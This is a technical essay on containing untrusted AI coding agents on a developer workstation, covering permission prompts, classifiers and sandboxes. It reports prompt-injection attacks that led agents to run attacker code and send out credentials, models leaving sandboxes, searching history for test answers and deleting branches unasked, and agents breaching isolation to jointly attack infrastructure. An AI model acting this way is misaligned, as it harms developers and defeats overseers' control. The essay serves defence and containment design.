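# Containing an untrusted AI agent on a developer workstation: what is needed beyond operator consent

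## What a coding agent can reach on a developer's machine

A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and use other tools for programming. Two examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both can run on a developer's own computer, where they edit the project, run its tests and install the libraries it needs. The person who starts the agent, called the operator, is usually also its safeguard, because the agent's software requests their permission before a risky step.

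Containment limits what the agent can do, using mechanisms outside the model that apply whatever the model decides. People who design these limits treat the model as untrusted, meaning they plan as if it might try any action open to it. This is a planning assumption, not a judgment of any particular model. The limits needed depend on how an agent acts on a computer and on whose authority.

### How the agent acts

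The model only produces text. A program called the harness sends it instructions and carries out the actions specified in its output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for OpenAI's harness. The harness builds a prompt from the operator's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "list the files in this folder". After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single operator request.

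The model reads every tool result, including text that strangers wrote, because each result goes back into the prompt. When the model runs in the cloud, as it does for Codex, normal use also sends the model's provider the contents of any file that a tool returns.

An agent's tool calls reach the machine through the file tools built into the harness, through shell commands and the programs they start, and through MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. The University of Vermont warns in its guidance on Claude Code that a control over either the file tools or shell commands does not automatically cover the other. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, so an MCP server has to enforce its own limits.

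The tools' authority depends on their operating-system permissions. A user account is the identity to which the operating system attaches permissions. A process is a running program, and by default it gets its permissions from whatever started it. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, disks and network connections for every process. When a process needs to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine, it sends the kernel a request known as a system call, and the kernel checks the process's permissions.

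When an operator starts an agent from a terminal, the harness runs under the operator's account. The shell that the harness starts, the test program that the shell starts, and any script in a downloaded library that the test program loads also run under that account. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex by default runs with a real user's permissions and can therefore do everything the user can do. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* states, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The kernel applies the same check to a command that the operator typed and to one that the model requested, because both come from processes of the same account.

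Inheritance also makes containment practical. If the operating system starts the agent's command with reduced permissions, every descendant of that command has the same restrictions, so nobody has to predict what a build script will start. Codex works this way, according to Wiesen, and Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* documents a Claude Code feature that does the same.

### The example laptop

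The example from here on is an imaginary laptop. Its owner develops a small web shop and starts a coding agent in the project folder, called the workspace. The table lists six things that matter on the laptop or are reachable from it. The right-hand column assumes the agent has no limits beyond those of the owner's account.

| Item | What it is | What an unrestricted agent could do |
|---|---|---|
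| Web-shop repository | The shop's source code and its history, in the workspace | Read all of it, delete unsaved work, alter code that the developer or the shop's servers will later run |
| SSH key | A secret file that proves the developer's identity to other machines, here to the Git host | Copy the key, or sign in with it as the developer |
| Cloud credentials file | Access keys for the account that hosts the shop | Read customer records, delete the database, rent servers at the shop's expense |
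| Browser profile | History, cookies and saved logins | Act in any session that is still open, such as webmail or the payment dashboard |
| Git host | The remote server with the team's shared copy of the code | Push altered code, read the team's other projects, delete branches |
| Package registry | The public server from which the build downloads libraries | Install and run a harmful library, or publish one if the laptop holds a publishing token |

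Real set-ups limit some of this access. The SSH key may have a passphrase, browsers encrypt part of what they store, and cloud keys carry only the permissions an administrator gave them. But by default, the agent still runs under the account that owns the files.

Much of the worst damage in the table happens outside the laptop. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before the model edits it, so the operator can undo a bad edit. Anthropic notes that these snapshots don't cover actions on databases, deployments and other remote systems. The operator also can't undo a disclosure. Once a key has left the machine, the operator can only replace it and find out what anyone did with it in the meantime.

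The products ship with somewhat tighter limits than this. According to Wiesen, Codex in its default mode can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the workspace and has no internet access unless the operator turns it on. Its read access would include the SSH key and the cloud credentials file on the example laptop, so the default relies heavily on the network limit to protect them.

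### Where the harm could start

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks by whether they come from the user, the model or an outsider. User misuse includes both malice and carelessness. An operator may tell the agent to bypass a check they find annoying, or to run a destructive command they don't understand.

A model misbehaves when it takes a harmful action that no one asked for. Anthropic has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models do not eliminate this risk. In Anthropic's experience, they make fewer simple mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

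In the most serious public case, in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal cybersecurity evaluations, and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the attack. The control that failed was an internal package service, which OpenAI had left accessible so that the agents could install software (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated on OpenAI's premises with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack.

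The tests differed from work on a developer's laptop because the tasks called for breaking into software and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also claims that the company's production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe, but METR's investigation did not cover that claim. The incident shows that agents can work around technical limits without anyone telling them to, but not how often they would do so in ordinary programming work.

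Outside attackers can attack the harness and its supporting software with conventional methods, or they can act through the model. In prompt injection, an attacker places text in what the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. This is possible because the agent loop puts the operator's request and the output of every tool into one prompt. The harness labels the parts of the prompt, and Bolin describes roles that indicate how much weight each part should carry, but these labels can only influence the model's response. The model may therefore follow a sentence planted in a project's documentation, a web page or a bug report instead of the operator's request.

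Training makes models harder to fool. Anthropic reports that, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. The second figure is more relevant to an attacker who can plant text in many places and wait.

In a June 2026 test, Tenet Security, a firm that specialises in protecting AI agents, planted false error reports in Sentry, a service that collects crash reports from running applications. Coding agents that fetched the reports to fix the errors ran the attacker's code with the developer's full privileges. Tenet claims the attack succeeded 85% of the time against agents including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and counts 2,388 organisations as exposed.

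These are the vendor's own figures, and the press accounts leave their basis unclear. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the 85% to controlled tests, while Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reports it alongside a trial against more than 100 real-world targets. Neither article breaks it down by agent. Different attacks on different set-ups produced the 85% and 0.1% figures, and the gap between them is a reason for caution in using either as a forecast. Tenet's more durable finding is that firewalls and endpoint security software raised no alarm, because nothing in the chain was unauthorised. The agent was allowed to read error reports and run commands.

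### Why the cause can stay unknown

An exercise at Anthropic shows how hard it is to separate the three sources in practice. In February 2026 a researcher sent an employee what looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among its routine steps was an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Twenty-five runs of a single prompt are weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. In this case, a simulated outsider wrote the instruction, a careless user passed it on, and the model followed it. A filter for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect, because the user had submitted the request.

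Either keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the loss, whoever was at fault. Anthropic likewise concludes that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on macOS. Its threat model treats the reason an agent turned hostile as "immaterial" and assumes that the agent fully controls everything inside the sandbox.

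On the example laptop, the planted command could take the cloud credentials only if the file was there to read and the network let the command send it out. Tenet overlooks these conditions when it holds, in The Next Web's summary, that the only point left to stop such an attack is when the agent decides to act.

This reasoning does not fully cover user misuse. An operator who can switch the limits off can do so out of impatience or because someone persuaded them. Containment protects against such misuse only to the extent that the operator cannot easily switch the limits off.

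### Two boundaries and one limit

Prasakis divides containment between two boundaries, with the sandbox in the middle. The south boundary separates the sandbox from the host workstation. It protects the host's running programs and every file the operator has not shared with the sandbox, and the threat there runs only from the agent to the host. The north boundary governs traffic with all other computers, on the local network and the internet. It keeps data in the sandbox from leaking out and protects outsiders from attacks by the agent. The threat there runs both ways, because hostile material can also come in.

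On the example laptop, the south boundary can keep the SSH key, the credentials file and the browser profile entirely out of the agent's reach. It can do little to keep the web-shop code secret, because the agent must read that code to be useful. Only the north boundary can stop the code from leaving. The Git host and the package registry are also beyond the north boundary, but it cannot block them completely because the work requires some contact with them.

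Restricting an agent's file access is worth much less if its network access is left open, and vice versa. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox for Claude Code, it warned that an agent with free network access could send out files such as SSH keys, and that an agent with free file access could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access.

What the two boundaries should achieve together can be put exactly. Anthropic splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage one could do. Training and filters work mainly on the likelihood. Containment works on the damage. Let A be the set of all sequences of actions that the environment allows the agent to complete, and let D(a) be the damage that a sequence a would cause. Containment aims to guarantee that

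max D(a) ≤ L, taken over every a in A,

where L is a loss that the operator or the employer has decided in advance they can bear. The probability that the model picks a given sequence appears nowhere in the condition. In words, the goal is a fixed limit on the damage possible if every decision the model makes is bad.

For the unrestricted agent on the example laptop, L would have to include the shop's customer records, its cloud bill and the team's shared code. If the agent could reach only the workspace and the model's provider, the worst case would shrink to the loss of any work the developer has not backed up, misuse of the connection to the provider, and harmful code that the developer later runs without checking it. The harm from this code is easy to forget because it happens on the host, or on the shop's servers, after the agent has stopped.

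The guarantee also depends on correctly describing A, the set of actions the agent can take. OpenAI's evaluation agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but both turned out to be possible. So A has to include everything the agent can do, including actions made possible by faults in the software that enforces the limits. A configuration file is weak evidence of what those actions are.

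## Where operator consent stops protecting the host

Manual approval is the most common way to manage the risks of a coding agent, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The harness holds an action until the operator approves it, unless it matches something the operator approved earlier. Because an approved action normally runs with the operator's permissions, a single mistaken approval on the example laptop could cause the developer to lose the SSH key, the cloud credentials or the shop's customer database.

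### The forms consent takes

The most familiar form of operator consent is a prompt for each action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent can read the project freely but needs the operator's approval to edit a file or run most commands. The prompt shows the command and a short description, and the operator can approve the command once, approve it and similar commands from then on, or refuse. Manual mode used to be the usual starting point, but in August 2026 Anthropic began starting new sessions on its individual and team plans in auto mode, where a second model, called a classifier, evaluates most risky actions in the operator's place.

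When the operator chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same repository, according to Anthropic's documentation. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. If the web-shop developer chooses "don't ask again" for the command that runs the tests, the approval also covers next month's test run, even if the tests have changed by then.

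Folder trust covers a whole project. A repository can carry its own agent settings, including hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments, and rules that pre-approve commands. Claude Code therefore shows a dialog when an operator starts it in an unfamiliar folder, and it withholds the project's pre-approvals until the operator accepts. Microsoft's VS Code editor has a similar dialog. VS Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains that the editor can't tell whether code is malicious, but the user knows where it came from. Once the user trusts the author, the dialog doesn't appear again.

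Operators also consent when they install a tool, such as an MCP server. Claude Code prompts separately for approval of servers listed in a project's configuration file. In VS Code, such servers can start without a further prompt once the operator has trusted the folder. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory against listing criteria but does not security-audit any MCP server, so the operator may be the only person who checks whether a server is safe.

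| Form of consent | What the operator has to know | Where attention has to go | What has to be true of the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action prompt | What the command will do, including through programs it starts | Every prompt, however many came before | The harness asks before anything runs |
| Remembered approval | Every future command the rule will match | The width of the rule | The command stays as harmless as it was on the day of approval |
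| Folder trust | Who wrote the project and what its settings do | The settings, before the click | Nothing in the project runs before the answer, and later changes are harmless |
| Tool installation | What the tool does and who controls it | The tool's source and publisher | The tool does not change after installation |

### Approval as a habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. Within weeks of the product's launch, it noticed that people were paying less attention to each prompt, which it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 97%.

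Most of what an agent proposes is harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that a reviewer is careless. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, a rate of 99%. A reviewer with a 93% rate has refused 70 prompts, which could include all ten dangerous ones or none of them, because people also refuse commands that are merely slow or irrelevant. Measuring vigilance requires knowing which prompts were dangerous and counting how many of those the reviewer refused.

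In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

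The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have clicked faster than they would on their own laptops, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. The decline within sessions is harder to attribute to low stakes, since the testers had equally little at stake at the start. It fits what NVIDIA calls habituation, in which people who see repeated prompts learn to approve them without reading.

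Fatigue also leads operators to grant wider permissions. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether, so operators in those sessions may never see a prompt that would have let them stop an attack.

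Experienced users auto-approve about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions and that interventions rise modestly with experience. Experienced users seem to have replaced checking each step with watching the agent's overall direction. That can work when an agent drifts off its task slowly enough to be stopped, but it offers little protection against a command that sends out an SSH key in under a second.

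### Code that runs before the question, and changes that come after it

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the operator had agreed to anything. In the most direct case, the harness read a project's settings during start-up and immediately ran any hooks in them, before it showed the folder trust dialog. A developer who opened a stranger's repository only to review it could have run the stranger's code before being asked whether to trust the folder.

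Anthropic fixed each flaw by making the harness parse or execute the project's configuration only after the operator has accepted the dialog. Anthropic advises other builders to treat opening a project and loading its configuration like requests from the internet, even though both feel local.

Two public records describe bugs that could open such a gap. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes a bug in the implementation of the start-up dialog. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how a routine version check on Yarn, a program that installs libraries, could execute project code before the operator accepted that dialog. These may be two of Anthropic's three bugs. Both have fixes, which operators who update by hand need to install.

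Claude Code does not show the dialog when a script starts it without an interactive terminal, but it still uses part of the repository's configuration. Anthropic recommends that operators decide in advance what an unfamiliar repository may run in these sessions, and it provides start-up options that ignore the project's settings or turn off its hooks.

Even a well-timed approval can go out of date. The web-shop developer may trust the repository on Monday and download a colleague's changes on Thursday, including a new hook. VS Code advises users to review a project's MCP configuration for changes by others. Anthropic notes that the operator can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version, but the owner of a remote tool can change its behaviour at any time after the approval. NVIDIA concludes that a harness should never store approvals for actions that would otherwise break its isolation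 rules, because one legitimate approval can enable a later attack.

Anthropic and Microsoft declined a security firm's reports by pointing to the folder trust prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (October 2026). Gal Weizman, a researcher at the firm, countered that everyone accepts the prompt and that it gives users "zero protection".

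Weizman argues that an agent is unusable in a folder the operator hasn't trusted. The products' design partly supports him. Refusing trust puts VS Code into Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal and other features, according to VS Code's *Workspace Trust*. An operator who came to use the agent therefore has a strong reason to accept. Weizman's "zero" is too strong, though, because someone who opens a stranger's project only to read it loses little by refusing. For everyone else, accepting mostly shows that they wanted to start work.

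### When the operator brings the harmful request

Consent failed for a different reason in Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, where 24 of 25 runs sent out the employee's cloud credentials. A permission prompt lets an operator stop an action they don't want. Here the attacker had already deceived the employee into wanting the pasted steps carried out, and the same employee would have answered any prompt about them. A very attentive reader might have noticed the outside address in the command, but the employee had already accepted the task as a whole.

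Model-level checks had nothing to detect either, because the theft matched the user's own request. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same.

The classifier in auto mode shows why this is difficult to fix. It treats the operator's messages as authorisation and anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. This works well against an agent that exceeds its instructions, but if a phishing attack tricks the operator into sending the attacker's text to the agent, the classifier treats that text as authorisation too.

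Anthropic has since added a category of actions, including sending secrets outside, that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. This rule might have stopped the theft if the classifier had recognised the transfer. But an operator can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and an attacker who has persuaded someone to paste a prompt may be able to persuade them to do either.

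After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat, to discuss it. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack, so the text could now reach a model without anyone pasting it. The staff added a marker to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### What an approved command goes on to do

Even an attentive operator with a genuine request can judge only what the prompt shows. NVIDIA's guide explains why this is not enough for coding agents in particular, which write code and run it to see the result. The harness can inspect a command and its arguments before it starts, but it cannot observe or control what the command does once it is running as a subprocess. A permitted program can then start a forbidden one, and the harness never checks the second program against its list of approved commands.

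Suppose the web-shop developer approves the command that runs the tests. The test program loads a library that the build downloaded from the package registry that morning. Code in the library runs with the developer's permissions, opens the cloud credentials file, and connects to a server abroad. The developer sees no further prompt because the harness started only one command. Approving that command was reasonable given the information in the prompt.

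Anthropic documents the same limit in Claude Code's permission rules. If an operator forbids Claude Code from reading a file, the harness applies the rule to its own file tools and to the common file commands it recognises, but not to a script that opens the file itself. A rule against a shell command matches the command's text, and the same program can be run with different text, so Anthropic states that the rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". In manual mode, only a prompt protects the workspace boundary, and a shell command that the operator approves can write anywhere the operator's account can.

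Operators could close part of this gap by reading code before approving it, but few people read every library their tests load. Anthropic expects the problem to grow as agents write more ambitious shell commands and operators run several agents at once. NVIDIA instead recommends operating system restrictions, which also apply to subprocesses.

### Letting a model approve

Auto mode addresses the problem of operator attention by using a classifier, which isn't subject to fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier, which receives only the operator's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it withholds tool results because hostile text usually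 arrives in them. A fast first stage returns yes or no and blocks uncertain cases. A second stage reasons through whatever the first one flagged.

Anthropic tested the complete system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it blocked 8.5% of the benign calls, which would bring back many of the interruptions that auto mode is supposed to remove.

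In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A system meant to relieve the operator of giving consent therefore still has to infer what the operator consented to from remarks that never addressed the action.

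A miss rate of 17% adds up over a long session. If each overeager action has an 83% chance of being caught, and the outcomes are independent, the probability of at least one miss in n such actions is

1 − 0.83ⁿ.

This gives about 61% for 5 actions and about 84% for 10. Here n counts only overeager actions, and a day of ordinary work may contain none.

Independence means that the chance of missing an action doesn't depend on whether the classifier caught the previous one. This is doubtful within a session, because a classifier that misreads "clean up the PR" once may well misread it again. Misses could therefore cluster, affecting fewer sessions but doing more harm in each. The 17% is also uncertain, because it comes from nine misses out of 52. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which puts the five-action figure at anything from about 40% to over 80%.

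For an untrusted model, the formula is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the actions resemble the ones Anthropic sampled, which came from agents trying to be helpful. A hostile agent could favour the kinds of action the classifier tends to miss. Auto mode partly limits an agent's ability to search for such actions by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

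The later evidence is more favourable to auto mode, at least compared with people. In the study with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%, so a tired human adds almost nothing to the classifier when commands are plainly dangerous.

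Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate across those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, no prompt injection succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of the same attacks succeeded against recent Claude models without auto mode, so the models' own resistance accounts for most of that result.

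Results also depend heavily on how clear the operator's instructions are. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports, second-hand, an 81% miss rate in an outside stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, objected in March 2026 that AI-based protections are non-deterministic, so an attack that fails once may succeed later. He also noted that auto mode's defaults let an agent install a project's listed libraries even when their versions aren't fixed, so it could install one that someone has tampered with. As in the subprocess problem, the harmful code never appears in the command. Willison prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic largely agrees about auto mode's role, describing it as one layer inside a sandbox and not a substitute for one.

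### What consent is still good for

Anthropic began with permission prompts for Claude Code because its typical operator is a developer who can read shell commands and often tell whether one fits the task. Such a developer also already installs software from strangers several times a week. Anthropic gave Cowork, its agent for general office work, a virtual machine instead, because office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands.

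Prompts are most useful against honest mistakes. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of the code) on a remote server. A developer who saw the branch names in a prompt could have stopped it, because they knew something the agent didn't. People do catch such mistakes, and some of the 52 overeager actions Anthropic collected came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Anthropic still recommends that operators personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

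People also review better when they are asked larger questions less often. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plan rejections are probably about taste or approach rather than safety, but they show that people read the plans. A sandbox makes many of the smaller requests unnecessary, which leaves people more attention for the rest. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in internal use.

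Careful review makes a harmful action less likely but not impossible. In the condition max D(a) ≤ L, A is the set of actions the agent can take. It includes actions that need the operator's approval, because the operator might approve them, so an approval prompt doesn't change the worst case. An action is excluded from A only if some limit blocks it even after the operator approves it. NVIDIA recommends that companies keep a list of critical files that no approval can unlock, and use case-by-case consent only for exceptions outside that list.

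## Choosing the isolation boundary: process sandbox, container or virtual machine

If a limit is to hold even after the operator mistakenly approves an action, something other than the operator must enforce it. On a workstation, this can be the host's kernel, a hypervisor running a second kernel in a virtual machine, or the physical separation between two computers. These options differ in what has to fail before the agent can escape, the resources they require, and which tools still work inside them. The choice of which parts of the agent to run inside the boundary matters just as much, because any part left outside has the operator's permissions.

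### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox is a set of operating-system rules that apply to a process and everything it starts. The agent's commands still run on the host's kernel, but the kernel blocks some operations that it would allow for the same user's other programs.

On macOS, the process sandbox is Seatbelt. The harness starts a command with a profile, which lists the files, network connections and other resources the command may use. The kernel checks each operation by the command or any of its descendant processes against the profile.

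Linux has several mechanisms that developers usually combine:

- **Bubblewrap** starts a command inside namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a group of processes its own view of the file system, the process list and the network. If the view leaves out the SSH key, the command has no path by which to open it.
- **Landlock** lets a process give up access rights before it runs anything risky, for example by keeping write access to one folder only. Neither the process nor its children can take the rights back.
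- **Seccomp** filters system calls by type. It can block calls that ordinary programs rarely need, which leaves a hostile program less kernel code to attack. A seccomp filter can't read the file name that a call refers to, so it can't replace the other two.

Codex uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS, according to *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026), a study of the source code of eleven harnesses. Landlock remains a fallback on Linux. On Windows, Codex runs commands with restricted tokens, which give a process fewer permissions than its user has.

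A process sandbox fails if a flaw in the shared kernel lets a restricted process gain privileges. It also fails if its rules allow too much or if a program outside the sandbox acts on the agent's requests. The last two problems are probably more common on a developer's laptop. For example, if the rules block writes outside the workspace but allow reads everywhere, the agent can read the cloud credentials file.

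### Rules that change while the agent works

One drawback of fixed rules for coding work is that they have to allow whatever any step needs. Installing the web shop's libraries requires network access, so the rules must also allow it while the tests run, even though the tests may not need it. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux process sandbox that can tighten its limits partway through a job.

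Sandlock uses Landlock and seccomp to enforce every rule it can settle in advance, such as which folders are writable. Some decisions depend on values that exist only at run time, such as the address a program is about to contact. For those, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox, which allows the call, refuses it, or carries out the operation itself.

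A hostile program could exploit a known weakness in such a check by passing the supervisor a permitted address, then changing it in memory before the kernel acts on it. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and uses that copy to make the connection. If it can't decide safely, it refuses the call.

On the example laptop, the program that runs Sandlock could watch for the test runner to start and then cut off the network. Wang and Zheng warn against treating the command's name as the boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it. The protection comes from removing network access, and the name is only a signal that a new phase has begun.

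Sandlock can also split a job into stages with different limits. A stage that reads private data can run without network access, and a stage with network access can receive only what the previous stage sends through a pipe. The developer still has to choose a sensible split, and a compromised stage can put harmful content into the pipe.

In ten checks by its developers, Sandlock blocked or allowed each action as the rules required. The checks covered simple cases, such as reading a forbidden file or exceeding a memory cap, so they show that the rules take effect but not that the sandbox would resist a determined attacker. Sandlock's threat model excludes flaws in the host kernel. The paper by Wang, who works for the company that publishes Sandlock, recommends a microVM for hostile workloads from several parties on one machine. A laptop has one owner, but an untrusted model's workload may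 still be hostile.

### Containers and gVisor

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it in namespaces that give it its own file system, process tree and network. The container shares the host's kernel, so code can escape by exploiting a kernel flaw, as it can from a process sandbox.

The strength of the isolation also depends heavily on configuration. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates a container's isolation as "setup dependent", and both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when correctly set up. Its example of a hardened container removes special privileges, makes system files read-only, cuts off network access and runs the agent as an ordinary user. It also limits the container to 2 GB of memory and 100 processes, so that a runaway command can't use up the host's resources.

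*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, a 2026 evaluation, found that frontier models reliably escape containers with common weaknesses, particularly misconfigurations. An operator who chooses a container should therefore start from a hardened configuration and have a reason for every added privilege or shared folder, since each one weakens the isolation.

On a Mac, tools such as Docker Desktop run containers inside a Linux virtual machine because containers need a Linux kernel. Code that escaped a container would land in that virtual machine and not directly in macOS. But containers need files from the developer's folders, so the virtual machine often has access to those folders, and the extra layer may protect less than it seems to.

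gVisor puts more software between the container and the host's kernel. It is a program that implements most of the Linux system calls itself. When code in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and handles most of the work without involving the real kernel. Hostile code would first have to exploit gVisor, and would then have only limited access to the host's kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers to run the code that Claude writes in the claude.ai chat service.

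gVisor slows the kind of work that software builds do. According to Anthropic, it adds almost no overhead to pure computation and makes simple system calls about twice as slow, but programs that open and close many files can run 10 to 200 times slower. Installing the web shop's libraries could be slowed this much because it could involve writing thousands of small files.

### Virtual machines and separate computers

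A virtual machine runs a complete guest system with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the program that runs the guest, uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's. The agent's system calls go to the guest's kernel. The host handles only disk, network and other requests made through the virtual hardware, and traffic through any deliberately opened channels, such as a shared folder.

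If the agent exploits a flaw in the guest's kernel, it gains control of the guest but not of the host. To reach the host, it would need a flaw in the hypervisor or in the code that emulates hardware devices, or an opening left by the VM's configuration. A microVM reduces this risk by leaving out most of the emulated devices.

Experts do not always consider a virtual machine the stronger choice. Anthropic notes that virtual machines aren't automatically more secure than gVisor, because much depends on the hypervisor's code. Prasakis accepts that microVMs isolate better than containers but leaves open whether they isolate better than Seatbelt, since Seatbelt is also enforced by a kernel and the answer depends on the threat model.

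On a developer's laptop, the practical consequences of a setup mistake may decide between a process sandbox and a virtual machine. A process sandbox starts on a machine that already holds the SSH key, the credentials file and the browser profile, so its rules have to hide each of them, and a forgotten rule can expose a secret. A new virtual machine contains none of these until someone puts them there, so forgetting a setup step usually just means that something doesn't work.

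A separate computer shares neither a kernel nor a hypervisor with the laptop, so the only remaining links are the network and the developer's accounts. If the developer signs in to the same cloud account on the second machine, the agent can damage the shop from there too. A cloud session also runs the agent on a separate computer, but someone else maintains it. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, Claude Code runs in a virtual machine on the company's infrastructure, and a proxy keeps the developer's token for GitHub, a code-hosting service, outside the virtual machine.

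### What each boundary costs

The table compares the options. Most of the start-up times come from Wang and Zheng's comparison, and the microVM memory figure comes from Anthropic.

| Boundary | Kernel | Start-up | Extra memory | Tool compatibility | GPU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Shares the host's | About 6 ms for Sandlock, 30 ms for bubblewrap | Almost none | The host's own tools, once the rules allow their temporary folders | Through the host's driver, if the rules allow it |
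| Container | Shares the host's, or that of a Linux VM on a Mac | About 300 ms for Docker | Little beyond the programs themselves | Linux tools installed in the container | Usually possible on Linux with the card maker's software |
| gVisor | Its own layer in front of the host's | About 200 ms | Some, for gVisor itself | Most Linux tools, with slow file-heavy work | Limited to certain cards |
| MicroVM | Its own | About 100 ms for Firecracker | Under 5 MiB for Firecracker, plus what the guest uses | Linux tools | Often none |
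| Full virtual machine | Its own | Usually seconds or longer | Often gigabytes for the guest | Any system the hypervisor supports | Needs a virtual GPU or a card given over to the guest |
| Separate computer | Its own, on its own hardware | None once it is running | None on the laptop | Whatever the second machine runs | Its own card |

These start-up times are rough. Wang and Zheng describe benchmarks only for Sandlock and Docker. On one six-core Linux machine, Sandlock started a trivial command 44 times faster than Docker. But their figure for Firecracker, Amazon's microVM program, is consistent with Anthropic's statement that Firecracker can boot in under 125 ms.

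Start-up time matters most when a harness creates a new boundary for every command. Over 500 commands, it adds up to about 3 seconds with Sandlock, 50 seconds with Firecracker and 150 seconds with Docker. If the whole agent runs inside one boundary, that boundary starts only once per session, which takes a third of a second even with Docker. Slow start-up is therefore a reason to avoid creating a fresh container for each command, but only a weak reason to avoid running the agent in a microVM all day.

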